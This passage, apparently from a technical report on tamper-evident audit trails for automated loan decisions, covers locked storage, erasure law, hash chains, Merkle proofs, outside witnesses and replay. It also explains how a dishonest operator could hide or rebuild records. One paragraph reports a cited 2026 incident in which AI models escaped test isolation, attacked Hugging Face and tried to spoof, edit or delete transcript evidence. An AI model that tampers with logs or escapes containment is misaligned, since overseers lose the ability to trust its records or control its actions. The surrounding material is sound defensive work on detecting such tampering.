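A lock preserves a false record just as well as a true one, including a record that somebody changed before the export.

Somebody can also hide a true record without deleting it. If they upload a file with an income of 13,000 under the same name, anyone who opens the file by name sees the new version. An ordinary delete request also hides the file, because S3 accepts the request and adds a delete marker. Dell's support note *ECS* explains why objects under retention could seem to disappear in its own S3-compatible system. The original is still in the bucket after either an upload or a delete request, so the examiner should ask for a list of every version and delete marker.

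Hiding the original is more serious if its lock is short, because the bank can delete it once the lock expires. An upload can override the bucket's default retention period with its own. Suppose the bank's export program locks the original for one day, and the bank then uploads the altered file with a lock of 25 months. On the third day the bank deletes the original. The examiner later finds a single version, which is in compliance mode and has the correct retention period but states the wrong income.

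AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* recommends rules that reject uploads with the wrong lock settings. An account administrator can edit such a rule if the bank attaches it to the bucket, but not if the bank sets it for the whole organisation. The bank's management still controls the organisation's rules, so an examiner would want to know their history as well as their current text.

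The lock also leaves a gap if the bank encrypts the records with its own key before uploading them. It protects the encrypted bytes but not the key, so someone who destroys the key makes the records unreadable without touching the bucket.

Finally, the bank can close its AWS account, which AWS describes as the only way to delete an object in compliance mode before its retention period ends. This would also destroy everything else in the account, but a bank could limit that loss by keeping a small account just for its audit records. Copying the locked files to a second account protects the records from this if someone outside the bank controls that account.

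### When the law requires erasure

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a firm to erase their personal data, and the firm must erase data it no longer needs even if nobody asks. Exceptions apply to data that the law requires the firm to keep and data it needs for legal claims. For example, an applicant generally can't make an EU bank erase a loan record while the law requires the bank to keep it.

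Write-once storage comes into conflict with the duty to erase when the lock lasts longer than the legal duty to keep the record. If the law requires five years and the bank locks the record for ten, the bank may have no legal basis to keep the data for the last five years and no way to delete it. As Scality points out, a legal obligation covers only particular data for a particular period, so it does not justify locking a whole bucket indefinitely.

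The simplest remedy is to have the lock expire when the bank's duty to keep the record ends, then delete the record. This works only if the bank keeps records with different retention periods in separate files, because each file has a single lock. The bank should also leave out personal data that is neither required by law nor needed for replay, such as the applicant's phone number.

Write-once storage can still conflict with the duty to erase if a court or authority finds that the bank should never have collected certain data, or if the bank wants a permanent log to prove that its history is complete. Engineers usually propose either destroying an encryption key or storing only hashes.

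The closest official guidance is the final version of *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data-protection authorities. A blockchain is a shared ledger from which participants can't easily remove a single entry. A locked bucket, unlike a blockchain, has one responsible owner and an end date, so the guidelines apply to it only by analogy.

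PPC Land (2026), a news site that covers marketing and data protection, reports that the guidelines' general rule is to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data-protection principles. If deletion is impracticable, the firm must be able to make the data effectively anonymous when someone validly asks for erasure, and it can't use the technology as an excuse for not complying.

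### Destroying a key

With this method, the bank encrypts each applicant's records with a separate key and keeps the keys outside the locked bucket. To erase one applicant's records, it destroys that applicant's key and every backup of it. The encrypted bytes remain, but nobody can read them, and the other records in the same file are unaffected.

During the public consultation, Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, asked the EDPB to confirm that destroying the key fulfils the right to erasure. In its report on that consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined to recognise specific cryptographic approaches as fully compliant. According to PPC Land, the EDPB accepts in the final guidelines that the data becomes unintelligible without the key, but only until someone breaks the encryption. That may eventually happen if a ledger lasts indefinitely.

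This objection is weaker for a locked bucket. If the lock ends after five years and the bank then deletes the file, the encryption has to hold for only five years, unless someone has copied the file. Destroying the key therefore seems a defensible interim measure, but a bank can't assume that an authority will treat it as erasure.

### Storing only a hash

The bank can instead keep the loan record in ordinary storage and put only its hash in the permanent log. But someone who knew everything in the record except the income could work it out from a plain hash by trying every whole number up to 100,000, which would take well under a second. To prevent this, the bank adds a long random number, called a salt, to the record before hashing it, and keeps the salt secret. Once the bank deletes the record and the salt, nobody can test guesses against the hash.

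According to PPC Land, the guidelines similarly state that hashes without a salt or secret key are generally not confidential enough for a public blockchain, and that even a salted hash is still personal data. Deleting the original and the salt can sometimes make the remaining entry anonymous. The bank would have to show that nothing else in the entry, such as an application number, can still be linked to the person.

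The guidelines also describe cryptographic commitments, which can hide the record more completely. In a common scheme, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, the bank converts the record into a number *m*, picks a random number *r* and stores

*C* = *g*<sup>*m*</sup> × *h*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *g* and *h* are public elements of a suitable mathematical group. For any other record, some other value of *r* would give the same *C*. Once the bank deletes *m* and *r*, no amount of computing power can recover the record from *C* alone. But this also creates a risk for an audit. Anyone who knows which power of *g* equals *h* can calculate a new *r* that makes *C* match an income of 13,000. Somebody other than the bank must therefore choose *g* and *h* in a way that leaves this power unknown to everyone.

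A bank that locks only a hash or a commitment loses the main benefit of write-once storage, because neither can restore an overwritten record. The bank can instead lock the full record for exactly as long as the law requires and keep only the salted hash in the permanent log.

### Replay after an erasure

Erasure usually ends the possibility of replay for that loan, although it need not damage the rest of the log.

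| What the bank erases | What an examiner can still check | Replay of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the whole record | The hash of the encrypted bytes, if the log uses that hash | Impossible |
| Only the key to the name and contact details | The income, probability, cut-off and refusal | Possible, if the record contains every input |
| The original record and its salt | That an entry existed at that place in the log | Impossible |
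| The whole record after the lock ends | Only what other logs or outside parties kept | Impossible |

Encrypting the name and contact details separately leaves the model's inputs readable. But an income, a postcode and an exact application time may still identify one person. In that case the bank has reduced the risk of identification without making the record anonymous.

Erasing one person's data can also affect the replay of decisions about other people. Suppose the bank's fraud rule counts recent applications from the same address. If the bank erases one of them, a replay may count two where the original system counted three. The bank can avoid this by storing the count in each decision record.

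A dishonest bank could use the same tools to destroy evidence and call it data protection. Banks should therefore log the date, legal ground and position of the affected record for every erasure, and keep the keys away from staff who make lending decisions. Regulation B sets a retention period of 25 months, so if an examiner finds two years after a refusal that somebody has destroyed the key to the application, a US bank can't explain this as routine deletion.

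## Hash chains, Merkle trees and outside witnesses

Locked storage protects the refused applicant's record only from the moment it is locked. A 32-byte hash of the record, held outside the bank since the day of the refusal, reveals any later change to the recorded income, wherever the bank stores the record. Hash chains and Merkle trees let a single hash of that size cover every record in the log.

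### Linking the records

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ‖ *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is record number *i* encoded as bytes, and ‖ means "followed by". H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which always returns 32 bytes. The chain starts from an agreed value *h*<sub>0</sub>, usually all zeros.

Records need a consistent encoding. Most programs would treat `{"income":31000,"score":0.58}` and `{"score":0.58, "income":31000.0}` as the same record, but the bytes differ, so the hashes differ too. If a software upgrade changes the order of the fields, an unaltered record will fail the check. A dishonest bank could also alter a record and blame the mismatch on formatting.

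RFC 8785, a specification for writing JSON data in one fixed form, removes most of this ambiguity. It sorts the fields by name, removes the spaces between them and allows only one way of writing each number. But it doesn't merge the two ways of encoding the é in an applicant's name, and very large whole numbers can lose digits unless the bank stores them as text. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that other kinds of evidence need equally explicit rules for timestamps, redactions and attachments. The simplest precaution is to keep the exact bytes that the recorder hashed.

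Suppose the refusal is record 3,120 in a log of 5,000. If someone changes the income to 13,000, the record no longer matches *h*<sub>3120</sub>. If they replace that hash, *h*<sub>3121</sub> is wrong because it covers the old hash, and so on to the end of the log. To hide the change, they would have to recompute 1,881 hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The library in *AuditWeave* verified 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds, and Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2 sealed 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds.

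The altered chain would then pass every check, but it would end in a different hash. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different chains can end in the same hash only if someone has found a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. For chains of equal length, the proof works backwards from the end:

1. Both chains end in the same hash. If the inputs to that last step differ, they are a collision.
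2. If the inputs are the same, the last records match and so do the hashes before them. Go back one step and compare again.
3. The chains differ somewhere, so this process must eventually reach a collision.

If one chain is longer, the comparison might reach the start of the shorter one without finding a collision. Some input in the longer chain would then have to hash to the agreed starting value, and finding such an input is as impractical as finding a collision. Storing the number of records next to the final hash rules this case out.

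### A Merkle tree over four records

Proving that a chain contains one record takes a lot of data. To convince an examiner who holds only *h*<sub>5000</sub>, the bank would have to hand over *h*<sub>3119</sub> and all 1,881 records from the refusal onwards, most of them about other people. Crosby and Wallach estimate that such a proof could take 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 KB.

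A Merkle tree hashes the records in pairs. With four records, the third of which is the refusal, the bank builds it as follows:

1. Hash each record: A = H(*e*<sub>1</sub>), B = H(*e*<sub>2</sub>), C = H(*e*<sub>3</sub>) and D = H(*e*<sub>4</sub>).
2. Hash each pair: P = H(A ‖ B) and Q = H(C ‖ D).
3. Hash the two results to get the root: R = H(P ‖ Q).

Changing the income changes C, and therefore Q and R. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes changes spreading upward in the same way in a tree of four records.

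An **inclusion proof** shows that a record belongs to the tree with a given root. Suppose the examiner holds R, and the bank supplies the refusal along with D and P. The examiner hashes the refusal to get C, combines C with D to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with R. If the income in the record has been changed to 13,000, the result doesn't match, and it is impractical to find substitutes for D and P that would make it match.

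Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576, a proof for one record in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. If the bank salts its records, the examiner learns nothing about the other applicants.

The way a Merkle tree is built affects whether different lists of records can have the same root. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, adds one byte before each record and a different byte before each pair of hashes when hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The system in *Agent Flight Recorder* fills an incomplete tree by repeating the last record, so the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 3 have the same root. A checker can still recognise the copy by its repeated sequence number.

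### Proving that the log has only grown

A root describes the log at one moment. The root changes as the bank adds records, so an examiner can't tell from two roots alone whether the bank also altered an old record. A **consistency proof** lets the examiner check that the old records are unchanged.

Suppose the examiner kept the root H(P ‖ C) from when the log had three records. The log now has four, and its root is H(P ‖ H(C ‖ D)). The bank sends P, C and D. The examiner checks that P and C produce the old root, and that the same P and C, with D, produce the new one. If the bank has changed the income, no single value of C fits both roots. For a million records, the proof contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

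An examiner needs both an inclusion proof and a consistency proof. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in today's log, but the bank may have rebuilt that log yesterday. Crosby and Wallach call a log tamper-evident if two checkpoints joined by a valid consistency proof can never have different contents for the same entry. If the bank provides that consistency proof and proves that record 3,120 is in the log at both checkpoints, the income in the record must be the same at both.

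Neither proof rules out that the bank logged a second, contradictory decision on the same application. To find out, someone has to read the whole log. In its description of such data structures, Google separates checks that every client should run from full audits, which it expects only a few dedicated auditors to do.

### Editing, truncation, rebuilding and split views

If someone careless or acting alone edits a record without repairing the chain, verification fails. In tests of the library in *AuditWeave*, verification caught all 2,000 edits, deletions, insertions and swaps. Presumably none of the deletions removed only the last event, because the remaining events would still form a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last record, because no later record stores its hash.

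Three other attacks leave a log that verifies perfectly:

- **Truncation:** the bank deletes records 4,991 to 5,000. What remains is exactly the log it had ten decisions earlier.
- **Rebuilding:** the bank changes the income and recomputes every later hash. The result is the log an honest bank would have if the applicant had earned 13,000.
- **Split views:** the bank keeps both versions. It shows the rebuilt one to the examiner and the original to a court where the applicant is suing. Each version has valid links, proofs and signatures.

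The examiner can't tell these files from an honest bank's, so she needs a checkpoint or root that the bank sent out before the tampering. A checkpoint for 5,000 records reveals the truncation because the bank can produce only 4,990. The bank also can't prove that its rebuilt log is consistent with an old root, which reveals the rebuilding.

To detect a split view, the examiner and the court have to compare their checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested logs forked at ten positions, and verification caught none of the forks without an outside anchor and all ten with one. If the bank signed both checkpoints, the signatures prove that it kept contradictory logs, even if no one knows yet which version is true.

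AI agents may attempt such changes too. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and attacked Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. A checkpoint kept beyond the agents' reach could have exposed changes to any records it already covered, though it would not have stopped the agents from making them.

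### Who can hold a checkpoint

The bank could print the latest root and record count on each refusal letter as a receipt, which would cover the applicant's decision and every earlier one. But people lose letters, and the bank might guess correctly that nobody has kept one. Crosby and Wallach therefore have clients pass each checkpoint to auditors immediately, so that a client who later sides with the log's operator can't withdraw it. Their design requires at least one honest auditor to check each checkpoint.

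A **trusted timestamp** needs no cooperation from applicants. Under RFC 3161, the bank sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time and never sees the record. This proves that the hashed data existed by that time, but not that it was the only version. On the day of the refusal, the bank could get timestamps for two logs, one with 31,000 and one with 13,000, and decide later which to show.

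A **countersigning witness** closes this gap. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed for the bank and requires a consistency proof before signing the next, so the bank can't get the witness's signature on two contradictory versions of the log unless the witness colludes. The witness has to store only one hash and one number for each log, and it learns nothing about the loans. The supervisor could act as the witness or appoint an audit firm.

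A **transparency service** keeps a public or shared log of statements from many organisations. The IETF's SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) working group has designed an architecture for these services. The bank signs its checkpoint and submits it to the service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof that anyone can check later. Contradictory checkpoints would both appear in the log, although someone has to look for them. The service could also show different logs to different people, so it needs auditors of its own.

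Finally, the bank can publish its roots on a **public blockchain**, where many independent computers keep copies. It has to announce in advance which account it will use. Otherwise it could publish several versions from several accounts and later reveal only one. *Agent Flight Recorder* accepts the first root published for each period and treats a later conflicting one as evidence of misbehaviour.

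The table assumes 30 decisions a second and, except for receipts, one checkpoint a minute. The delays are rough estimates. The last column gives the maximum number of records that can follow the last confirmed checkpoint.

| Holder | Who must be trusted | Delay | Records not yet covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with a receipt | The applicant, to keep and produce it | Arrives with the decision | All since the last receipt that someone kept |
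| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | 1 second | 1,830 |
| Countersigning witness | The witness, not to collude with the bank | 5 seconds | 1,950 |
| Transparency service | The service and its auditors | 5 seconds | 1,950 |
| Public blockchain (Ethereum) | The network, to keep running and not to rewrite its history | 15 minutes | 28,800 |

*Agent Flight Recorder* uses 100 transactions on a test network to estimate the cost of publishing roots on a blockchain. At the fees it assumes, one root costs about $6.89 on Ethereum itself and $0.0023 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A bank publishing one root a minute would pay about $9,900 a day on Ethereum or $3.30 on the cheaper network. The paper calculates the unprotected period from the time between roots and leaves out the time the network needs to confirm them.

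The paper recommends a public chain when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. A supervisor can tell the bank which witness to use, so the main advantage of a blockchain matters little. A witness is also faster and seems the better choice for a bank. The bank can also put copies of its checkpoints in locked storage, preferably in an account the supervisor controls.

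With any of these holders, the bank can delay a checkpoint while it alters recent records. The holder should therefore know when to expect the next one and raise an alarm if it is late.

### From evolving keys to agent recorders

The early designs dealt with intruders. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every record. The logging machine uses the current key *A*<sub>*j*</sub> to compute a tag for the chain so far, then replaces the key with a hash of itself:

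*tag*<sub>*j*</sub> = MAC(*A*<sub>*j*</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)  and  *A*<sub>*j*+1</sub> = H(*A*<sub>*j*</sub>)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value, or tag, that only someone with the key can compute. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in at record 3,500 finds only the current key. Because a hash can't be reversed, the intruder can't recover the earlier key needed to compute a valid tag for an altered record 3,120.

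A bank that secretly keeps its first key can forge every tag, so this method doesn't protect against the operator. To prevent deletions, Schneier and Kelsey point to write-once disks and paper printouts, and mention that the investigator Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also suggest an early form of witnessing, in which machines enter each other's latest hashes in their own logs, so that altering one log creates a conflict with the others.

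Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found that an intruder could still cut off the newest records, because the trusted machine has no count of how many to expect. An intruder could also alter records from before the break-in and leave their old tags in place. If a reader then asked the trusted machine to check only the final tag, it would report that the log is sound. It would detect the alteration only when it received the whole log and checked every tag.

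A log can guard against truncation by merging all its record signatures into one and deleting the separate ones. An intruder who deletes the newest records can't remove their share from the combined signature, so verification fails. However, checking one record then requires checking the whole log.

Another weakness of schemes with a shared secret is that the public can't verify them (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2011). In a financial audit, a supervisor that held the first key could also forge tags, and the bank could accuse it of doing so.

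Crosby and Wallach built a tree-based prototype for logs whose keepers are not trusted. It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with signing moved elsewhere. It can also delete old events under agreed rules and prove that it removed nothing else, which would help a bank delete records whose retention periods have ended.

Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, applied Merkle trees to the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Domain owners can search its public logs for certificates they never requested. Loan records are confidential, so the public couldn't search them, but a bank could send each applicant their own record with an inclusion proof.

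*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system that records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. An intruder who takes full control of a machine may try to alter the record of the attack before the logger has protected it, so Nitro computes a tag in the operating system's kernel as soon as each event occurs. It keeps one running tag for each processor core and sometimes saves an encrypted copy of it. If the copies weren't encrypted, the intruder could cut the log back to an earlier point and present the tag from that point as the current one.

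In seven stress tests, each run 30 times, Nitro lost 0% to 2.2% of the log data, compared with 31% to 98% for QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system. The researchers report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better in everyday use. If Nitro drops a record after computing its tag, verification would probably fail, and an auditor might mistake the overload for tampering.

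Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Nitro can't prevent an intruder from wiping the disk. It also doesn't protect entries written after the intruder takes control, and the auditor must share Nitro's starting secret. It therefore helps against someone who breaks into the bank's servers but not against the bank itself.

The 2026 agent recorders usually add far less delay than the 4 milliseconds Beshane measured for a flush to disk. The library in *AuditWeave* needed 22.42 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 for adding the event to an unprotected list. The full system in *Agent Flight Recorder* took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, and its records took up 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds, because the recorder closed a batch and signed its root.

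*AuditWeave* states that its chain can't by itself expose someone who controls the storage and recomputes the whole chain. The paper leaves outside anchoring to future work, and its system doesn't check whether the recorded information is true. *Agent Flight Recorder* acknowledges the usual gaps, such as actions that bypass the recorder and false entries made after someone takes over the machine. Its system also doesn't capture the model's internal workings or communication outside the recorded tools, and new records remain unprotected while the blockchain is unavailable.

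Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, use a hash chain for the audit list of a screen-sharing assistant. They state that the chain doesn't prove the list is complete, or reveal truncation or entries lost in a crash.

### Signatures that must last for years

A broker must keep some records for six years, so an examiner in 2032 may have to rely on a signature made in 2026. By then, someone may have stolen the signing key or broken the signature algorithm.

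A thief who steals the bank's private key in 2028 can sign a false checkpoint and date it 2026. Forward-secure signatures limit the damage by having the signer replace the private key regularly, for example every day, and delete the old one, while the public key stays the same. The thief can then sign only for the day of the theft and later. But the bank could secretly keep its old keys and backdate checkpoints itself. An outside timestamp guards against backdating by either the thief or the bank, because a checkpoint dated 2026 should also have a timestamp from 2026.

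Timestamps also rely on signatures, so the bank has to renew them while the old algorithm is still secure:

1. In 2026, the bank gets a timestamp for its checkpoint.
2. In 2027, it combines the checkpoint, its signature and the first timestamp, and gets a new timestamp for all of them that uses a stronger algorithm.
3. In 2031, someone breaks the 2026 algorithm.
4. In 2032, the examiner verifies the 2027 timestamp. It shows that the old signatures already existed when nobody could practically forge them.

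One Merkle root can cover thousands of old checkpoints, so renewal takes little work. The bank must renew before the signature scheme is broken, because after that the old signatures could be forgeries. If the hash function is weakening, the bank must also hash the original records again with a new function, because a new timestamp on the old hashes would still rely on the weak function to connect them to the records.

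To alter the loan record months later, someone has to find a second record with the same hash as the original. A bank that plans the change before logging the record has an easier task, because it can choose both versions and look for any pair with the same hash. Hash functions usually become vulnerable to this second attack first. Brömme uses SHA-512 in an example as a cautious choice for long-lived records but does not consider SHA-256 unsuitable today.

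The need to replace algorithms became more pressing in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms or describe any methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had supported the US government's call for a faster move.

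A bank can't tell from the statement whether its own signatures are affected, so it should renew its old timestamps with a post-quantum algorithm now. According to the statement, the weaknesses don't affect SLH-DSA, one of the NIST standards, which builds its signatures entirely from hash functions such as SHA-256. That is some reassurance about hashes, but it doesn't prove that a hash chain is safe, because a chain depends more on resistance to collisions than SLH-DSA does.

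A signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers may still be insecure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens one such scheme, HAWK. Signing each checkpoint with two unrelated algorithms would protect it if only one of them failed.

Post-quantum signatures are larger than conventional ones. A common version of ML-DSA, another NIST standard, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for the widely used Ed25519. If a bank made 30 decisions a second, signing every record with ML-DSA would add about 8.6 GB a day, while signing one checkpoint a minute would add less than 5 MB.

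The witness should also keep its own copy of every checkpoint. If the bank's signature algorithm fails in 2031, an examiner who trusts the witness's files can still compare the loan log with the root from 2026 without relying on any signature.

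## Replaying the decision pipeline from the log

A checkpoint from the day of the refusal can show that nobody has changed the loan record since, but not that the record was right when the bank sealed it. If the logging code wrote an income of 13,000 when the model used 31,000, every hash will still match. An examiner can look for such faults by running the bank's code on the recorded events and comparing the results with the record.

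### Computing the state from events

Software built on **event sourcing** keeps a log of everything that happened and computes its current state from that log. Instead of overwriting a field called "status", it adds an event and applies a fixed function:

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *e*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state before event *e*<sub>*t*</sub>. The loan file starts empty. The application adds an income of 31,000 and a requested amount of 9,300, the credit bureau's response adds the applicant's debts, the model adds its output of 0.58, and the refusal closes the file. Replaying the same events in the same order gives the same final state on any machine at any time, as long as *f* uses only the state and the event.

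Developers often use replay to recover from crashes. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, a restarted agent works out what to do next from its log. Rewinding the agent uses the same computation on a shorter part of the log. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building programming agents, reports that saving an event takes less than a millisecond and recovery takes less than 20 milliseconds.

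Recomputing the state is a weak audit, though, because if the log contains the event "loan refused", *f* will produce a refused loan whatever the income was. The examiner has to recompute the refusal itself by running the bank's code on only the inputs that came from outside it (the application, the bureau's answer and the model's output) and checking that the result is a refusal.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source agent system with two replay modes. Permissive mode, the default for loading an old run, takes the recorded events from the log. An examiner needs strict mode, which runs the code again, compares each new event with the recorded one, and stops at the first that differs. Two runs of Nakajima's demonstration, which produces 671 events with 103 model calls, gave identical logs because the software supplied recorded responses instead of calling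 a model.

### What makes a replay differ

In practice *f* often depends on things outside the log. Suppose the credit model uses the number of months in the current job, and the bank's code calculates this from the current date. The applicant had been in the job for eight months. A replay two years later computes 32, although nobody has altered anything.

The remedy is the same in each case: the bank records the value that the code used, and the replay supplies it again.

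| Source of difference | How it could affect the loan | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Clock readings | Eight months in the job become 32 | The time the code used, with its time zone |
| Random numbers | The bank sends one refusal in 50, chosen at random, to a person for review | The number drawn |
| Lookups in changing data | The fraud rule counts recent applications from the same address | The count it found |
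| Outside services | The credit bureau now reports different debts | The request and the full response |
| Order of reading partitions | A neighbour's application may count or not, depending on which the code read first | The position of each event, in reading order |
| Code and rules | The cut-off has since moved from 0.60 to 0.55 | Hashes of the program and the rule file |
| The model's output | The bank has replaced the model | The score, before rounding |

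A score of 0.5996 is below the cut-off, but a log that rounds to two decimals records it as 0.60. The replay would then approve a loan that the bank correctly refused under its rules.

Some systems forbid code from using such sources directly. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a framework for controlling the risk of agents' actions, bars the decision function from reading the system clock and instead supplies the time as an explicit input with a fixed time zone and precision. ActiveGraph has similar rules on clocks, random numbers, new identifiers and outside calls, but it doesn't check the code in advance, so a function that reads the clock runs normally the first time and fails only under strict replay.

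A bank should therefore test replay long before an examiner asks for it, with the test machine's clock set a year or two ahead. Testing on the same day as the decision isn't enough, because the code would again compute eight months.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides a decision's dependencies into those that are deterministic, those a firm can capture in a snapshot, and those that change and that nobody captured. Replay can't cover the uncaptured ones. The paper also notes that the log alone can't reveal an undeclared input. A mismatch during replay may reveal one, but only if the input's value has changed since the decision.

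Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much one uncaptured source of randomness can affect a replay. They took 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps, and reran the agents' recorded code in fresh copies of it without calling a model. With the declared settings, including a fixed random seed at the start, 42 of the 71 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

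Most of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings were harmless. In 25 runs, the printed text differed because login tokens expired. When the researchers let these runs continue, 24 reproduced the recorded database changes and test results, and the other didn't finish. In the remaining four runs, the output and test results matched but the database contents did not.

One pair of replays matched on everything the researchers had compared, including the database contents. The researchers then made the same request for a password reset code in both. The replies were identical, but the databases stored different codes because the random number generators had reached different positions.

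The study covers one old version of one test environment, so its rates don't apply to banks. It still shows that an examiner shouldn't treat every mismatch as tampering, or assume that all the other values match because the final decision does. The bank should state in advance which values a replay compares.

### The fields of a decision record

A record that supports replay contains everything in the right-hand column of the table above, along with what the code computed from it. For the refused loan it could look like this:

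| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier and sequence number | Decision 70412-1; number 5,211 in its series |
| Time used by the code | 12 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Application as received | Income 31,000; amount 9,300; job started in July 2025 |
| Answers from outside services | Credit bureau: debts of 4,200, with the full response |
| Values looked up | 3 recent applications from the same address |
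| Random values | 0.37 (a person reviews the refusal if the number is below 0.02) |
| Events read, in order | Partition 2, offset 61,040; partition 4, offset 88,209 |
| Code and rule versions | Hash of the program; hash of the rule file with the cut-off of 0.60 |
| Model version and settings | Hash of the model file; settings used |
| Derived values | Loan-to-income ratio 0.30 |
| Request sent to the model | Income 31,000; ratio 0.30; debts 4,200; 8 months in the job |
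| Model's output | 0.58 |
| Result | Refused, because the score is below the cut-off |

The hashes only identify versions, so the bank must also keep the program, the rule file and any software needed to run them for as long as it keeps the record.

Identifying a model only by a name such as "credit-model-latest" is a common mistake, because the provider can later point that name to a newer version. *The Agent Flight Recorder* (Pan, 2026), a blog post for engineers unrelated to the audit-trail design with nearly the same name, describes what a team finds in its logs after an agent's first serious mistake. The provider had switched the model's name to a newer version two weeks earlier. Nobody had saved the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or logged the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. A bank that uses a language model needs to record the exact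 model version, the system prompt, the temperature and the documents the model read.

The captured inputs can take much more space than a credit score. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the log of a typical eight-event run compresses to about 1.1 KB without them. Rhodes and Kang estimate that the inputs for an agent that reads long documents may add 10 to 100 times that amount.

### Stepping through a replay

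The examiner, or a technician working for the supervisor, runs the recorded version of the bank's program on a machine with no network connection. A small replay program stands between the bank's code and everything outside it.

1. The replay program supplies the application and the recorded time. The bank's code computes eight months in the job and a ratio of 9,300 / 31,000 = 0.30. Both match the record.
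2. The code asks the credit bureau for the applicant's debts. The replay program checks that the request is the recorded one and returns the recorded answer.
3. The code asks how many recent applications came from the address, and the replay program returns 3.
4. The code prepares its request to the model. The replay program compares this with the recorded request and returns 0.58, without running any model.
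5. The code compares 0.58 with 0.60 and refuses the loan.
6. The code asks for a random number, gets 0.37 and doesn't send the refusal for review. The result matches the record.

This match proves that the recorded decision follows from the recorded inputs, model output and rules. It doesn't prove that the applicant stated an income of 31,000, or that the model would return 0.58 for that request. The examiner would have to run the model to check the score. Rhodes and Kang likewise describe replay as a test of internal consistency.

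Without the comparison in step 4, which is easy to leave out, replay can miss an altered record. Suppose the record contained only the income, the score, the cut-off and the refusal, and someone changed the income to 13,000. The replay program would still return 0.58, the code would refuse the loan, and the altered record would pass.

ActiveGraph prevents this by storing each model response under a hash of the whole request. With an income of 13,000, the code produces a different request, and the log has no response for it. In strict mode, the replay stops. In permissive mode, ActiveGraph calls the model for a new answer and continues. This is convenient for a developer who has edited a prompt, but it hides the mismatch an examiner is looking for.

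### Consistent and inconsistent alterations

With the fuller record, replay detects a change to the income alone. It computes a ratio of 9,300 / 13,000 = 0.72, but the recorded ratio is 0.30, and the replayed request to the model doesn't match the recorded one either.

A more careful person also changes the ratio and the request. The replay then passes even if the score is still 0.58, because it takes the score from the record. Running the model on the altered request might reveal that 0.58 is wrong, so the person also replaces the score with the model's real output for an income of 13,000, say 0.41. Every number now follows from the others, and the only remaining error is that the applicant never stated that income.

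This limit applies to any replay. Let *x* stand for everything the bank's code receives, including the model's output, and *F* for the code. The record contains *x* and a result *y*, and the replay checks whether

*y* = *F*(*x*)

Replaying the pipeline *F* can rule out logged results that don't follow from the logged inputs, but it can't show whether the bank received those inputs. If someone replaces the original input with an invented input *x*′ and the original result with *F*(*x*′), the altered record still passes the check. A hash of the original record, held outside the bank, can expose the substitution.

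| What happened | Replay | Hash held outside the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Someone later changed only the income | Detects it | Detects it |
| Someone later changed the income, the ratio and the request | Misses it | Detects it |
| Someone later changed the income, the score and everything derived from them | Misses it | Detects it |
| Faulty logging code wrote the wrong income on the day | Detects it | Misses it |
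| The bank sealed an invented but consistent record on the day | Misses it | Misses it |

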